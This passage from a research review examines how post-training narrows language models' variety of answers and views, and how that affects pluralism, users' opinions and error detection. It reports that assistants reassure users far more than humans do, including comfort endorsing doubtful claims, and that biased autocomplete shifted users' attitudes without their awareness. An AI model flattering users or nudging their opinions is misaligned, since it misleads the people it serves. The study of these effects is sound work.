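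Training methods act on one model at a time, so the trend within individual models is more relevant to narrowing. Qiu and colleagues caution that model size and design also changed between releases, so no single cause, including training, can account for the trend.

### Where training loses variety

A base model has learned only to continue text from a very large collection. Comparing it with the assistant made from it shows how much variety the later training removes. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base models and assistants from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a language model labelled eight features of each story, such as genre, location and the main character's name.

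Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while the reverse was true of assistants. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking an assistant to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one response, narrowed the gap with base models but didn't close it.

Springer and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to supervised fine-tuning on narrow data. In their training runs, the models that fitted the fine-tuning data most closely produced the least varied stories, and adding more examples reduced the variety further. Supervised fine-tuning is mode-covering, but it covers only the modes in its data, so a model that closely fits demonstrations with few kinds of story will produce few kinds of story.

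Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy after every stage. They used the version with 7 billion parameters, which has three lines of descent from one base model:

- Think, which reasons at length before it answers. Its fine-tuning data came from two other language models.
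- Instruct, which answers directly. Its developers started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained it further on answers from a broader set of sources.
- RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Think and Instruct also went through direct preference optimization (DPO) between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks. Variety here means the embedding distance among 16 answers to the same prompt.

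| Line | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss happened in fine-tuning, which left it with 38 percent of the base model's variety. Developers retrained the fine-tuned Think model on broader data to make Instruct, which regained some of the lost variety. This suggests that narrowing is partly reversible, though DPO then removed most of the gain. Qiu and colleagues found that answers from two separately trained open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, also became more alike after DPO, with the embedding distance between them falling from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172.

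The figure for RL-Zero seems to contradict the theory that a fixed reward favours a single answer, but it may reflect the model's errors, since a model that makes many different mistakes also scores as varied. RL-Zero's versions solved 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On one set of programming tasks, less than 10 percent of the loss of variety remained, so the training had mostly removed errors. The proportion was 38 percent on another programming set, 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, and 83 percent on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. The harmful share of the narrowing depends heavily on the task.

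Their results also show that counts of distinct wording can be very misleading. On a story-writing task, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On contested topics, Think's variety of meaning fell by 78 percent, but Karouzos and colleagues warn that their measures can't show which perspectives disappeared, if any did.

They conclude that changes made when a model is used can't fix the problem alone. Their evidence is thin, because the change they tested was to stop Think from reasoning before it answered, which few people would expect to restore variety. The prompting experiments by Springer and colleagues are better evidence for the same conclusion.

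### Rewards that rank equally good answers

The reward used in training could add to the narrowing. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models, which developers train to predict what people prefer. The scores tracked human ratings less closely among answers of similar quality and among answers that raters disagreed about. If a reward model gives two equally good answers different scores, reinforcement learning will favour the higher-scoring one even though it is no better.

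The drop in correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because answers of similar quality differ so little that even an excellent judge would show a lower correlation. A more direct test would be whether different reward models prefer the same one of two equally good answers. A preference shared by many reward models could push different developers' models in the same direction.

Training can also increase variety if it rewards variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduced MoDA, a reinforcement-learning method in which one model answers each prompt under six numbered roles. An answer earns a bonus for differing from the most similar of the other five answers, but only if it meets a quality threshold. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original model, Qwen3-8B, gave 18 different shades, and the trained one gave 40. The trained model's average score on seven tests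 of general ability rose by about 10 percentage points.

The numbered roles work much like the extra input c in InfoGAIL and have the same limitation. If experts split 60/30/10 on a question, the bonus would reward the model more for splitting its answers evenly, or for inventing a fourth position, than for matching the experts' proportions.

### Reassurance in personal advice

Advice offers a test closer to the question of views, because a good adviser sometimes has to disagree with the person asking. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, took 1,280 situations that people had described on Reddit, each with the top-rated human reply. They had a language model sort replies into five approaches:

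- reassuring support that respects the person's own judgment;
- constructive challenge;
- neutral practical help;
- comfort that endorses doubtful claims or takes the decision away from the person;
- harsh criticism that offers no way forward.

By this count, 46 percent of human replies were reassuring, compared with 91 to nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. People also adapted to the situation. When a post's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, 93 percent of human replies took an approach other than reassurance, compared with 26 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, the most flexible of the three models.

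Kumar and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3 on 1,652 situations to find where the habit of reassuring users came from. The share of reassuring replies was 26.9 percent in the base model, 70.2 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 78.2 percent after DPO, and 74.0 percent in the final version. They repeated the classification of replies with two other language models as judges. The table gives total variation distances calculated from the published shares.

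| Judge | Source of replies | Reassuring | Effective number of approaches | Distance from human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Base model | 26.9% | 3.73 | 0.43 |
| | Final model | 74.0% | 2.33 | 0.35 |
| | People | 42.3% | 4.08 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Base model | 4.4% | 2.48 | 0.57 |
| | Final model | 37.2% | 3.01 | 0.39 |
| | People | 27.1% | 4.47 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Base model | 5.5% | 2.72 | 0.56 |
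| | Final model | 40.3% | 3.05 | 0.39 |
| | People | 29.0% | 4.70 | 0 |

All three judges' labels showed a large rise in reassurance, but only GPT-5.4-nano's showed a fall in variety. The other two judges classed most of the base model's replies as unhelpful comfort, so by their labels it already had little variety. Under every judge, the final model was less varied than people but closer to their mix of approaches than the base model was. Even where the base model's effective number of approaches was close to the human number, it used them in different proportions than people did.

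Kumar and colleagues then trained the final model to imitate human replies through supervised fine-tuning. This was not adversarial imitation, because there was no discriminator. The effective number of approaches, as measured with GPT-5.4-nano, rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, at or slightly above the human level. But 178 people with experience of giving advice, who ranked the replies without knowing their source, placed each imitating model above the original in only 23 to 26 percent of rankings, both for what the recipient would want to hear and for what would help in the longer term.

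The imitating models had recovered the range of approaches without learning when to use each one. Where the human reply was a constructive challenge, 57 to 68 percent of the models' replies were harsh criticism. The effective number doesn't measure this, because it pools one reply from each situation. A model that picked its approach at random, in the same proportions as humans, would get a perfect score.

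The demonstrations may also be a cause. GPT-5.4-nano classed 26 percent of the human replies as harsh criticism, and upvotes on Reddit can reward a cruel joke. The raters never saw the human replies, so the study can't distinguish poor imitation from faithful imitation of poor advice. An adversarial method might correct some misplaced harshness, since a discriminator given both the situation and the reply could learn where people are harsh, but it would still reward harshness in those situations.

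Copying the human approach but not the wording worked better. Kumar and colleagues had the model write several replies to each situation, fine-tuned it on the one whose approach was closest to the human reply's, and then used reinforcement learning with a judge of quality. In a second study, 159 raters ranked the resulting model above the original 56 percent of the time for longer-term help and about half the time for immediate appeal, but they also saw slightly more potential for harm in its advice. None of the 13 training recipes they compared used a discriminator, but the result suggests that a discriminator for advice should receive a description of the approach and the situation, without the wording.

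### Choosing a baseline

Whether adversarial imitation narrows a model depends on the baseline. Suppose experts split 60/30/10 over three positions, a model trained in the usual way splits 90/8/2, and an adversarially trained model splits 75/20/5. Their effective numbers of positions are 2.5, 1.5 and 2.0. The adversarially trained model is narrower than the experts but broader than the model a developer would otherwise have released.

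For a developer choosing a training method, the right baseline is a model trained the usual way, and the evidence from Olmo 3 shows that such a model can be very narrow. The comparison between VARL and RLVR in story writing is therefore informative, even though neither model fully matched the human stories. A comparison with the experts' own distribution is still needed, because a method can produce more variety than a narrow baseline and still lose a view held by a minority of experts. That comparison also helps avoid rewarding variety for its own sake.

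The base model is a poor substitute for either. It is varied partly because it makes mistakes, and in the advice study it was further from the human mix than the finished assistant was. If a report said that adversarial training "lost 40 percent of the base model's variety", readers could not tell whether the lost answers were errors, habits of internet text or positions that the experts hold.

A fair experiment would start supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with a fixed judge, and adversarial imitation from the same model and demonstrations, then compare how far the resulting models are from the experts at similar levels of quality. The demonstrations should be chosen as carefully as the method, since even a perfect discriminator would have limited Think to the range of the two language models that supplied its fine-tuning data.

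The starting model matters as well, because a discriminator's reward can make an answer more common only if the policy still produces it. In the advice study, Kumar and colleagues drew repeated samples from the final Olmo model for 77 situations in which the human reply had contained a challenge. At least one constructive challenge appeared only 8 percent of the time with six samples per situation, and 21 percent of the time with 64. Adding guidance derived from the human reply to the prompt raised the 64-sample figure to about 45 percent, so the model could often write challenges that it almost never offered without guidance. Adversarial training that began from this model with eight samples per prompt would rarely have a challenge to reward. It would be more likely to have one if developers applied it before the stages that made challenges rare, or used guided prompts to generate some of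 the samples.

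## Whether a range of views survives

There is no direct test of how adversarial imitation affects a model's range of views, so the closest evidence comes from studies that compare released models with opinion surveys. They mostly find that post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, moves a model's answers away from the public's and concentrates them on fewer positions. But post-training can also make a model more likely to present several positions in one answer, so whether it counts as narrowing the model's views depends partly on how a model ought to represent disagreement.

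### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can represent people who disagree:

- Overton pluralism: an answer presents every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully adopts a view or perspective on request.
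- Distributional pluralism: over many samples, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A model can have one kind of pluralism and lack the others. The table gives three examples for experts who split 60/30/10 over positions A, B and C.

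| Model's behaviour | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out A, B and C in every answer and never argues for just one | Yes | No | No |
| Argues for A unless the user asks for B or C | No | Yes | No |
| Argues for one position at a time, in shares of 60/30/10, whatever the user asks for | No | No | Yes |

Exact distribution matching directly produces only distributional pluralism. If every expert argues for a single position, none writes an answer that sets out all three, so the best discriminator scores such an answer 0. Adversarial training would then remove balanced answers, however useful readers found them. It would encourage balanced answers only if the demonstrations were balanced. Similarly, it would reward the model for arguing for C on request only if some training prompts included such requests.

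### Comparing models with opinion surveys

The survey method goes back to Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of the US public. For each question, they recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer letter, then compared these probabilities with the answers of the whole public and of 60 demographic groups.

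Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. If everyone surveyed answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always gives the next answer down is one step away, and one that always answers "not at all" is three. Total variation distance would be 1 for both. They converted the Wasserstein distance into a score on which 1 means identical shares.

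All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models was. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback did worse than its base models. For example, the base model davinci scored 0.79 for similarity to political moderates, while the later text-davinci-003 scored 0.71. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, and its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. However, AI21's feedback-trained model scored about the same as its base models.

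Sorensen and colleagues found a similar change on an international set of survey questions. After post-training, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers and those of US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3.

These studies used models that are now old, and they relied on answer letters. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three newer base models, and the assistants made from them, on 59 four-option economics questions that Pew had asked in 2019. The models answered in free text, as if in an interview, and a language model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The researchers also asked the models to state what share of people would choose each option. The table gives total variation distances from the human answers, averaged over the general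 public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

| Model family | Base model, sampled answers | Assistant, sampled answers | Assistant, stated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.185 |

The assistants' sampled answers were much further from the human ones than the base models' were, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled the assistants at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. But the base models did hardly better than a guess that gave each option a quarter of the answers, which would have a distance of 0.271. Some of their advantage over the assistants may therefore come from spreading their answers out.

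Other results suggest that the base models reproduce some of the structure of public opinion. Their Wasserstein distances were 0.42 to 0.46, clearly better than the even guess's 0.58. The differences between their simulated groups also correlated with the real differences (0.61 to 0.75), but were only about 70 percent as large. The assistants made the groups about twice as different as they really are.

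The last column of the table matters most for whether views are lost. The assistants described the public's opinions more accurately than their own answers reflected them, and Claude Opus 4.6 described them better still, with a distance of 0.142. So an assistant can retain information about minority views that it seldom expresses. Developers can also train a model to sample views in the right proportions if they already know those proportions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) did this without a discriminator, using opinion questions with known national shares and a simpler task of drawing coloured balls from an urn. On new prompts, the error fell to 0.03 or 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the untrained model at its best temperature setting.

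### Problems with multiple-choice surveys

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and a chatbot's answers to them may not match what it writes in conversation. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined a popular political questionnaire. Most researchers who used it had forced models to pick an option. When the models didn't have to pick one, they gave substantively different answers. Their answers also changed depending on how the researchers forced a choice, how they paraphrased the questions, and whether the models could answer at length.

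*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the same questionnaire as a consistent basis for large comparisons, and cites earlier evidence that models lean in the same direction on many different tests. This is a fair defence of using it to measure a model's average leaning, but it doesn't help much with range, since very different mixes of positions can have the same average.

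Technical choices can also change the result greatly. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models and compared their answers with those of people in several countries. When one model, Mistral 7B, reasoned before answering, its squared difference from the average US answers was 0.022 with ordinary sampling and 0.188 when the program always took the most likely word. The difference between the US and the UK is 0.009, and between Germany and Iran 0.069. This one setting therefore determined whether the model appeared fairly close to Americans or much further from them than Germans are from Iranians.

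Libovický also checked whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral set-up that came closest to the US averages did badly on this test, with a pattern of correlations 1.62 away from the American one, while national populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. A model can therefore match the share of people who give each answer and still combine opinions in ways that people seldom do, which a discriminator can't detect if it receives one answer at a time.

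A model's self-reports are generally a poor guide to its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared questionnaire scores with observed behaviour on five traits and found that the two agreed only for verbosity.

### Views in longer answers

Studies of longer answers avoid the multiple-choice problem but need a way to classify what a model wrote. *IssueBench* (2025) built 2.49 million realistic requests for writing help on 212 political issues. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) ran a similar test on 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election and counted the issues on which at least half of a model's texts fell into one stance category. The share ranged from 46 percent for DeepSeek to 79 percent for GPT.

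The dominant category also differed between these two models. It was neutral or ambivalent in 77 of GPT's 84 cases, while DeepSeek's texts mostly supported the proposition on 38 issues. A text labeled neutral could carefully describe every position or blandly avoid them all, so GPT's higher percentage doesn't show that it offered readers fewer views. No model's texts mostly opposed any proposition, which may partly reflect how the researchers selected and worded the propositions.

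Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, make the strongest case that post-training loses little of value. They put 434 disputed questions to versions of Llama 2 7B, asking each question five times, and had GPT-4 classify each answer as yes, no, both or other. The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers varied between samples. The post-trained assistant was more consistent and presented both sides much more often. On another set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 tended to rate a base model's answer as unhelpful when it contained something that the assistant's answer lacked.

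However, an answer can present both sides and still leave out other views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 people in the US to write their views on some of 60 contested questions and rate how well answers from eight models represented those views. The participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used the votes to group the participants by viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a view if the people who held that view rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

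On gun control, for example, this method found six viewpoints. An answer that included only the case for stricter laws and one mixed position would cover two of the six, or 33 percent, even though about 66 percent of participants held one of those two views. Lake and colleagues might have classified the same answer as presenting both sides.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the eight models they tested covered 35 to 41 percent of viewpoints on average. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the figure to only 69 percent. The test is demanding, though, because people can feel poorly represented by an answer that mentions their position. When each view was weighted by the number of people who held it, seven of the eight models scored below a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group. The study included no base models, so its results don't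 show how much coverage training had removed.

Models with better coverage tended to score as more slanted on an earlier measure of political neutrality. The correlation was −0.41 across only seven models, so it could easily be due to chance. Coverage and neutrality are still different, since a model can seem neutral by giving a centrist answer that leaves out most views.

A prompt that reveals what the user believes can also reduce coverage. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, models given such prompts covered fewer of the claims people make in real discussions. Asking a model to adopt different personas can increase coverage. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 raised 98 percent of the topics that human book reviewers raised as a result, but all the models covered far fewer of the reviewers' perspectives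 than of their topics.

The human answers that models miss tend to be the unusual ones. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compared five models with people on two creativity tests and on Harry Potter fan fiction. On the fan fiction, a model's passages were similar to 47 percent of the human passages on average, while a second human sample of the same size was similar to 89 percent. The gap was widest for the human responses that least resembled the others. These tasks measured ideas and style, but models may miss rare opinions too.

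### Narrow experts and narrow training

A model can lack a view because the experts who wrote its demonstrations didn't hold it, or because training removed it. No matching method can fix the first problem.

Suppose a profession splits 60/30/10 over positions A, B and C, but the experts a developer recruits split 80/18/2, and the trained model splits 90/9/1. The model's total variation distance from the profession is 0.30, of which recruitment accounts for 0.20 and training for 0.10. Perfectly matching the experts' distribution would raise position C from 1 percent of answers to 2 percent, but reaching the profession's 10 percent would require different experts.

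Survey comparisons usually measure only the total distance between a model's answers and the public's, which doesn't separate the effect of who rated the answers from the effect of the training itself. Santurkar and colleagues found signs of both. The answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, which fits the published description of the workers who had rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model. Almost none of those workers were 65 or older, and the models represented that age group poorly. But text-davinci-003 was also nearly certain of one answer to most questions. Even a fairly uniform group of people would disagree more than that, so the concentration probably arose in training rather than from the choice of workers.

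To separate the causes, researchers have to ask the same questions of the wider population, the recruited experts and the trained model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends stating separately how a model should respond to disagreement and whose judgments define success. A developer who reports only that a model "matches the experts" has not settled whose judgments define success.

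### Whether users' writing and opinions converge

If many people rely on a model with a narrow range, their own writing and opinions might become more alike. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues tested this in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), in which 247 people each wrote two short essays. Some wrote alone, some had help from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and some had help from both models, each with its own role. The researchers used a language model to extract the main ideas from the essays, then compared them using embeddings.

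| Help with writing | Average similarity of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 |

The difference of 0.013 between one assistant and none is statistically significant but small, and it's hard to say how many lost ideas it represents. Help from one assistant also raised the essays' quality by 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Two assistants seemed to preserve the original variety, but the difference between using two and using one could be due to chance (p = 0.065), and the roles may have mattered more than the second model did.

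Earlier studies had similar results. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Padmakumar and He (2024), in which people who wrote argumentative essays with a feedback-trained model produced a less diverse set. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI help improved essays but made their structures more similar, and that a different prompt could reverse the effect on structure.

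The evidence on opinions is stronger, though it comes from deliberately one-sided assistance. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people received biased suggestions as they wrote about social issues. In a later survey, their attitudes had moved towards the suggested position, and most were unaware of the bias. A Particle.news article, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that warnings about possible bias did little to reduce it.

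A half-point shift doesn't necessarily make people more alike. If everyone moves by the same amount, the average changes but the spread stays the same. Opinions converge only if people who start further from the model's position move more. The experiments do show that a model which always favours the same side could push many users in that direction.

Switching between models may not cancel such a push. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured changes in people's views over 4,088 conversations with six models and found no significant difference between the models' effects on any of 12 topics. Some of the change may reflect learning, since it was related to the changes earlier researchers observed when members of the public met to deliberate on the same topics.

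*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) studied how opinions converge in groups. Opinions stayed most varied in a network made up only of people, and negative opinions disappeared in a network that mixed people and models. But the researchers ran each of these two conditions only once, so the results are very weak evidence.

### Whether a model should mirror disagreement

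The case for mirroring experts' disagreement rests on the combined effect of a model's answers. If 100,000 people ask whether their city should charge drivers and the model always argues for position A, none of them gets an argument for B or C. If its answers split 60/30/10 among A, B and C, about 40,000 people do. Sorensen and colleagues argue that variation between people is information rather than noise, and that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. When researchers use a model to simulate a survey population, the purpose is to match that population's distribution of answers.

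Critics of this approach focus on the person who sees only one answer. One user in ten would get the case for C without learning that nine experts in ten disagree with it. Six in ten would get the case for A without learning that there was any dispute. Someone who asked twice might get opposite advice.

Some minority views are mistaken, and a model that matched its experts exactly would repeat their mistakes. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a distributional model would reproduce harmful opinions as often as people express them, and they suggest limiting it to reasonable answers. Someone then has to decide which answers are reasonable, and they might exclude a minority view that is correct but not yet recognized as correct. Santurkar and colleagues warn that an exact match with public opinion may be undesirable, so they intend their measurements for understanding models, not as a training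 target.

A single answer that gives each position and the number of experts who hold it would address much of both sides' concern. The user would learn about C and how little support it has, which also reduces the risk of false balance, where a fringe view appears equal to a widely held one. Assistants may be well suited to this, since they describe public opinion more accurately than they reproduce it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to present several perspectives in one answer, which is a different objective from distribution matching.

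A balanced answer is usually better for a direct question, but someone who asks for a persuasive speech or a short play about a driving charge wants one coherent position, and may not say which. The model then has to choose, and its choices across thousands of such requests determine which arguments circulate. Distributional pluralism is most useful for these tasks.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same disagreeing experts, one copy by supervised fine-tuning and the other adversarially. Most datasets, like that of Damani and colleagues, have only one answer per prompt, so the test would need new data. It could run as follows:

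1. Forty experts write short essays on each of 300 contested policy questions, and each expert labels the position that the essay takes.
2. The researchers use half of the experts' essays for training and keep the other half for comparison. They also leave some questions out of training entirely.
3. Each trained model answers every question 200 times.
4. Judges who don't know which model wrote an answer sort the answers by position.
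5. The researchers compare the shares of each position within each question, at similar levels of quality.

The comparison has to allow for the small number of experts. Even if a model matched a 60/30/10 split perfectly, its total variation distance from a random group of 20 experts would average about 0.11. Yang and colleagues handled this by comparing equal numbers of human and model responses with a second human sample, and the same approach would work here.

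Twenty experts are too few to show whether a model has halved a 10 percent minority on one question. Over 300 questions, though, the standard error of the experts' average minority share would be about 0.4 percentage points, so a general fall from 10 to 5 percent would be obvious. The researchers would need to identify each minority position from the training essays and measure its share in the other essays. Otherwise they would tend to pick positions that were rare only by chance.

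Training on one essay per question would show how much the usual kind of dataset contributes to any loss of range. Comparing discriminators with and without the position among their features would test whether the limits Wiliński and colleagues describe apply to views.

The researchers should also ask each model to argue for every position and to write a balanced overview. If the adversarial model argues for C in only 3 percent of its ordinary answers but argues for it well when asked, it has lost distributional pluralism but kept its steerability. If C is equally rare in both models' answers, the cause is probably something they share, such as the starting model.

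The design needs 12,000 essays, about half the number of human stories that Damani and colleagues used. The main difficulty would be finding 40 qualified people who disagree about each question.

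## Whether errors become harder to catch

A loss of variety can hide a model's errors, because people and programs often treat disagreement between answers as a sign of doubt. Post-training weakens some error detectors that rely on this disagreement, though the effect varies widely between models. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, which limits how well one can check another. Almost none of this evidence comes from adversarial imitation, and no published study appears to have tested whether models that imitate the same experts share more errors.

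### Disagreement between samples

A simple way to look for errors is to ask a model the same question many times. In self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, the most common answer wins, and its share of the samples gives a rough measure of confidence. This works well when answers are numbers, but "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" count as different answers unless something groups them. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy for this purpose in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. The method has three steps:

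1. The model answers the question several times, typically about ten.
2. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The program computes the entropy of the groups' shares.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Canada four times and answers Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once. The effective number of answers is 2.8, which suggests that the model is guessing. If every answer means Ottawa, the entropy is zero.

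The entropy would also be zero if every sampled answer were Toronto. Agreement is useful when the repeated answer is right, but the method can't tell whether it is. When Li and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on reading-comprehension questions, all ten answers were identical for about 12 percent of its hallucinations. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such cases "stubborn hallucinations". *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they know the right one.

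*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports an extreme case. Two image-reading models, run five times on a test of visual bias, gave their most common answer about 93 percent of the time but were right only 18 percent of the time.

### Whether post-training weakens the detectors

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) counted how often all ten answers to a question fell into one group. On 790 questions about common misconceptions, this happened 40 percent of the time when a program grouped answers by shared letter pairs and 79 percent when it used embeddings. On a subset of 200 questions, the letter-pair figure was 1 percent for the base model Qwen3-14B and 28.5 percent for the assistant made from it.

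Semantic entropy is zero for all such questions, so it can't rank them by risk. But the count includes questions on which the model was consistently right, so it overstates the harm. The rate also varied widely by model, from 5.5 percent for a small Llama assistant to 1 percent for a Mistral one and 0.5 percent for Tülu 3. Answer length may matter too, but Liu's tests gave conflicting results. In a test on 50 questions, the rate fell from 32 to 8 percent when the length limit rose from 40 to 200 tokens, but in a test on 200 questions it was still 33.5 percent at the longer limit.

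A better test compares how often a model repeats an answer with how often that answer is right. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives in 70 percent of samples are right 70 percent of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 such tests, with 50 samples per question. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, but post-trained models were often overconfident.

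They also compared three stages of one model, Mistral 7B. The base and fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, while the version with DPO was much less so. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why likelihood training should produce calibrated models, at least when a model can predict its own mix of answers before it starts writing. If a model gave its most common answer 70 percent of the time on a set of questions, but those answers were right for only 60 percent of them, lowering the probability of those answers would improve its fit to the data. Training should find such an easy improvement. The argument doesn't cover training on rewards.

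Two studies suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more confident in wrong answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), RLVR on mathematics raised a model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model became more accurate but more overconfident. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tracked 25 problems during training without an answer key. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

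Very low variety can be harmless. Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 answers from a finished Olmo 3 model to a school mathematics problem had an effective number of only about 1.3. The Think version solved most such problems, so most of that agreement was on right answers. Their embedding measure would also rate two solutions as nearly identical if they differed only in the final number. Self-consistency compares the final numbers, so it might still detect the disagreement.

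The damage also appears partly reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning restored calibrated confidence to a model already trained with reinforcement learning. For mathematics and trivia, the model was fine-tuned on its own correct answers.

Li and colleagues trained three assistants on several wordings of each correct answer, then used DPO to favor varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. They measured the detector's AUC, which is how often it gave a wrong answer a higher entropy than a right one. The combined training gave a higher AUC than both the original model and ordinary fine-tuning in all nine pairings of model and dataset. The largest gain over an original model was from 0.732 to 0.839, where ordinary fine-tuning alone reached 0.803. The models' wrong answers varied more in meaning after training, although the training data varied only in wording.

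Some detectors avoid the problem by using the model's internal scores for each word, which can indicate uncertainty even when the finished answers are all alike. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes one such detector, which raised the AUC from 0.716 to 0.761 for an 8-billion-parameter model on one dataset.

### The same accuracy with fewer warnings

None of these studies used a discriminator, but a simple example shows why the question matters for imitation. Suppose every question has two possible answers. On 10 percent of questions, 70 percent of the experts are wrong. On another 30 percent, 10 percent of the experts are wrong, and on the remaining 60 percent, every expert is right. One policy gives each answer as often as the experts do, and another always gives the experts' majority answer.

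| | Matches the experts' shares | Always gives the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Three samples disagree | 14.4% | 0% |
| All three samples are wrong | 3.5% | 10% |

The two policies are equally accurate, but repeated sampling exposes many of the first policy's errors and none of the majority-only policy's. If there were more questions on which only a few experts were wrong, the majority-only policy would make fewer mistakes than the first. A developer would then have to weigh higher accuracy against losing any warning about the remaining mistakes.

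Ideal adversarial imitation would produce the first policy, but in practice it may not preserve the within-prompt variety that these detectors need. Damani and colleagues' story-writing results concern pooled variety, so they don't show whether repeated sampling would still reveal errors.

Even a model that imitated its experts perfectly would be calibrated only to their beliefs. If 70 percent of them believe something false, the model will assert it in 70 percent of samples, so its most common answer will be wrong.

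### When models check one another

Developers often have several models judge an answer and accept the majority verdict. Suppose three models are each wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 2.7 percent of cases (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three in 0.1 percent, so the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If the models always err together, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, the same as a single model.

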